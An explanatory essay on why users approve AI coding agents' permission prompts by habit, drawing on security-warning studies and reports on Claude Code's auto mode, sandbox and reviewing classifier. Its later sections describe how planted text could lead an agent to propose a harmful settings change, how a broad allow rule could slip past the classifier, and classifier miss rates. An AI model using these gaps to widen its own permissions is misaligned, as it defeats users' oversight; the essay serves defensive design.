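A user may approve a genuine, clearly worded prompt without reading it. One possible cause is habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly. This happens largely unconsciously, as the brain compares a new prompt with its memory of earlier ones and pays less attention if they look alike.

Approving prompts without reading them can also be a sensible decision. In 2009 the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are often acting rationally, because following it takes time every day and the harm it prevents is rare. A programmer who has approved 500 test runs without trouble may reasonably decide that the next request isn't worth reading.

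Users who are habituated to the prompts and users who have judged them pointless look the same to an observer, because both quickly answer Yes. Changing how the prompts look can regain a habituated user's attention, but a user who finds them pointless will probably keep ignoring them until more of them are worth reading.

### What repetition does to attention

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, to look for habituation to warnings. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further repetitions. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, held attention better.

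*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed the effect over five consecutive days. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw each of 40 security warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest varied, with a symbol, a red background or some movement added. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 points in an image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

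Those participants only had to rate how severe each warning was, so the researchers ran a second experiment with real choices. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked Android apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on those four. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

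At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

The students knew the rule, so ignorance can't explain the decline. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so some students may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. Students in both groups could have concluded this, so it doesn't easily explain the gap of 21 percentage points between them. The students also had more reason to keep reading than an agent's user does, because over a third of their warnings listed a risky permission.

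Vance and colleagues also summarise two online experiments in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues changed the text of a dialog that people had been clicking through repeatedly. In the 2013 experiment, only 14% of people noticed the change immediately. In the 2014 experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the proportion who noticed by about two-thirds.

### Why most people heed some warnings

Some people never read a warning in the first place, so habituation does not explain every ignored warning. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed others installing apps in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. In both groups, about 17% of people looked at the list.

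Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in the laboratory study, ten didn't know the permission list existed. Another ten knew about it but didn't look, though three of them said they used to. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many apps asked for it. That could be habituation, or she may have learned correctly that such requests are normal. Reading the list wouldn't have helped everyone, since only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

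Browser warnings were much more effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings during ordinary browsing. The table gives the percentage of warnings that users clicked through to reach the page.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

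Users therefore heeded five of the six warnings most of the time. In earlier laboratory studies, people heeded warnings much less often, partly because the studies tested older designs and partly because people feel safe in a laboratory or want to finish the task.

The differences between the warnings are consistent with users making reasoned decisions. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but a certificate warning often meant only that someone had set up a server badly. Akhawe and Felt write that clicking through such false alarms may be "safe and rational".

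But the results also fit habituation. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome showed its warning on every visit. Chrome users also clicked through the most common certificate error more often and faster than other certificate errors. They dismissed about half of those warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. The more frequent warnings may also have been false more often, so the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

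Both explanations predict poor attention to an agent's approval prompts. A browser shows a warning when something looks wrong, but an agent may ask for approval of ordinary work all day.

Vendors also can't count on programmers to be more careful than other people. Users of Chrome's nightly test version, who are probably more technical, clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate of ordinary users. Firefox's malware warning showed no such difference, so technical skill doesn't always have this effect.

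### Habituation to prompts that look alike

People can be habituated to a warning they have never seen before if it resembles prompts they already dismiss routinely, an effect researchers call generalisation.

Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) varied the wording and presentation of a consent request shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the request looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to consent. People had apparently clicked through so many licence agreements that they accepted similar-looking requests out of habit.

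Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested generalisation more directly in *The Fog of Warnings*. They paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, a small notification showed the person's score, and they had to click to continue. Some saw a security message after the first picture, before any notifications, while others saw it after 14 notifications.

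A request for access to the user's location looked very much like the score notification. After the 14 notifications, the probability that people would allow it rose from about 25% to 46% (an odds ratio of 2.6). A request to install a browser extension looked somewhat less similar, and the increase in acceptance was smaller and only borderline statistically significant. Messages about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros looked quite different, and people weren't significantly more likely to accept them.

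To check whether people were just tired, the researchers showed others a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People responded to it about equally fast at either point, so fatigue probably wasn't the cause. However, the messages differed in content as well as appearance, and hardly anyone agreed to save the program even at the start, so resemblance may not explain the whole difference.

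*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports two field experiments and another brain-imaging study. It found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over less to warnings that look different from them or require a different kind of action.

If an agent asks about a new hook in the same box, with the same Yes button, that it uses for running tests, the user may approve the hook out of habit, even if they have never seen a request for one before.

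### How often people approve Claude Code's prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and the company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Anthropic believes a rate that high suggests many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people read the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. A perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of the prompts and someone who never reads them would approve 100%, so the rate barely distinguishes between them. How often people approve the harmful prompts would be a more useful measure.

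Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants, so users have many more reasons to reject a plan than to reject a command that runs the tests.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study, and during each session one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The reviewing model in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

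The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like habituation, although Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when the command would appear, and people who get through 50 prompts may click faster to begin with. Habituation during the session also can't explain most of the failures, because the testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. They may have brought the habit from other software. The code also wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose, and programmers working on their own projects might do better.

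The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it announced auto mode as the default in the same post, but the gap between auto mode and the testers is too wide for modest flaws in the study to explain.

#### When users stop the prompts themselves

Tired users approve prompts carelessly, and they also create grants to stop the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The wording doesn't make clear whether those are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive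 sessions started in the mode that skips approval prompts.

Users who turn off approval prompts have already given their agents much of the authority that an attacker would try to gain by changing the settings. A vendor that adds prompts to protect users may lead more of them to turn prompts off.

### Asking less often

A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts without anyone having to judge the commands. Commands run freely inside fixed limits, and the user gets a prompt only when a command needs to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced this feature for Claude Code and reported that it cut prompts by 84% in internal use. The remaining prompts should also be more informative, because each concerns something unusual.

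The 84% figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, so a developer whose work constantly needs the network or files elsewhere on the machine may see a smaller reduction. A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from taking a permitted but unwise action. Anthropic warns that if the sandbox allows network access, the agent can still leak any data it can read.

Even so, InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic now argues for fixed limits on files, the network and the environment where code runs, instead of relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. That makes sense for settings, since a read-only file stays read-only even when the user is too tired to read approval prompts carefully.

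Auto mode replaces most of the remaining prompts with its reviewing model, or classifier, which works in two stages. The fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and the slower second stage reconsiders only what the first has flagged. Anthropic tested the two stages together on three sets of actions:

- It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions.
- It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.
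- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

The 17% represents only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, though the experiment with paid testers suggests that few people do.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The same error could affect settings if the classifier treats a user's complaint about too many prompts as a request for a new allow rule.

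Under Anthropic's standard instructions, the classifier should block changes to the agent's own permissions. But Claude Code normally lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier. The classifier can therefore review a change to a settings file there only if the file is on a separate list of protected paths.

Auto mode also ignores allow rules broad enough to let almost any code run, including rules that cover every Python command. An attacker who got an agent to add such a rule would gain nothing from it while the user stayed in auto mode, but the rule would take effect once the user switched to manual approval, perhaps to be more careful. Anthropic admits its list of overly broad rules is bound to be incomplete.

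Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with approval prompts switched off and no classifier, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the resistance. The attacks aimed at harms such as data theft and financial fraud, so the test doesn't show how auto mode would handle a small, plausible change to a settings file.

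Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found more weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. When Anthropic first released auto mode as a preview, *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. That still makes sense for work where one missed action could do serious damage.

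### One harmful change among 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer answers 20 approval prompts a day for 50 working days, or 1,000 in total. The prompts all look alike, but 997 are for routine commands, two are for settings changes the developer wants, and one is for a harmful settings change that planted text led the agent to propose.

The table shows how often the harmful change would get through, depending on the chance that the developer catches it. The last column assumes three harmful changes instead of one, with the same chance of catching each. The first two rows use the rates from Anthropic's experiment, and the others are illustrative.

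| Chance of catching a harmful change | A single change gets through | At least one of three gets through |
| :- | -: | -: |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 83% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 48.8% |
| 95% | 5% | 14.3% |

A developer who catches 80% of harmful changes still has roughly an even chance of missing at least one of three. In practice, catching the first might put them on guard and make later attempts less likely to succeed. But they may approve the first one, and a single changed setting can be enough for the attack to succeed.

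Reading all 1,000 prompts carefully, at 30 seconds each, would take 8 hours and 20 minutes and find one harmful change. Many developers would consider that a poor use of a working day, which is essentially Herley's argument.

If sandboxing removed 84% of the prompts, about 160 would remain, or roughly three a day. Reading them all would take 80 minutes. The developer would rarely see 50 in one session, so the testers' early catch rate of 17% might be a better guide than 5%. At that rate, the harmful change would still get through 83% of the time.

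Now suppose the agent uses a separate, distinctive prompt for settings changes. The developer sees it three times in 50 days, and one of the three changes is harmful. Reading all three prompts carefully takes 90 seconds. The prompt is too rare to cause much habituation, it doesn't resemble the routine ones, and the developer has a good reason to read it. If the chance of catching the harmful change rose to 50%, the attack's success rate would fall from 95% to 50%.

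Nobody has shown that a separate prompt for an agent's settings would achieve 50%. The developer might notice the prompt and still not understand what the change does. The calculation also assumes that an attack occurs. For a developer who never encounters one, all three prompts are harmless and still take only 90 seconds.

### Making the remaining prompts harder to ignore

Changing a prompt's appearance has the best experimental support. In the three-week app experiment, it preserved much of the students' caution. After Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice stand out, the proportion of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

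But moving or flashing prompts would irritate someone who works with an agent all day, and a prompt that never looks the same twice is easier to imitate. A fixed design reserved for settings changes avoids both problems if it stays rare, so the agent should use it only when a change widens its permissions.

Disabling the Yes button briefly gives the user time to read, but many will look at something else while they wait. A five-second delay would add only 15 seconds over three prompts, but over 1,000 it would waste 83 minutes, and the annoyance could push more people to switch the prompts off.

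Evidence conflicts on whether extra clicks affect what people choose. Akhawe and Felt found that they did little to deter people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. In Firefox's three-click certificate warning, 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. But in a field experiment with cookie banners, *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) found that putting options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards the options that were easier to choose.

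The difference is probably how much people wanted the result. Someone who has decided to visit a website will click again to get there, while many people hardly care which cookies they accept. A developer who wants the agent to finish its task is more like the person trying to reach the website, so requiring extra clicks to approve would achieve little. It would still help to make No the easiest answer and let the agent continue the task without the new setting.

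Typed confirmation takes more effort than clicking Yes. Before saving a new endpoint, the software could ask the user to type the address. The user would then have to look at each part of it, and may notice that they don't recognise the company. Typing a fixed word such as "confirm" would soon become as automatic as clicking Yes. Even when typing the address, users don't have to judge whether it is safe, and some people find typing difficult. Typed confirmation is best kept for the few changes that could expose credentials or start a program in every later session.

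The routine prompt also needs to change, because when it offers "don't ask again" beside an ordinary Yes, a user who approves prompts out of habit can grant a lasting permission as quickly as they approve a single command. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either chosen that option for a shell command or used the mode that skips prompts. The routine prompt could offer only one-time approval and leave lasting rules to the separate settings prompt. This would be less convenient for developers, and many would probably look for a way around it unless a sandbox or auto mode kept the number of prompts down.
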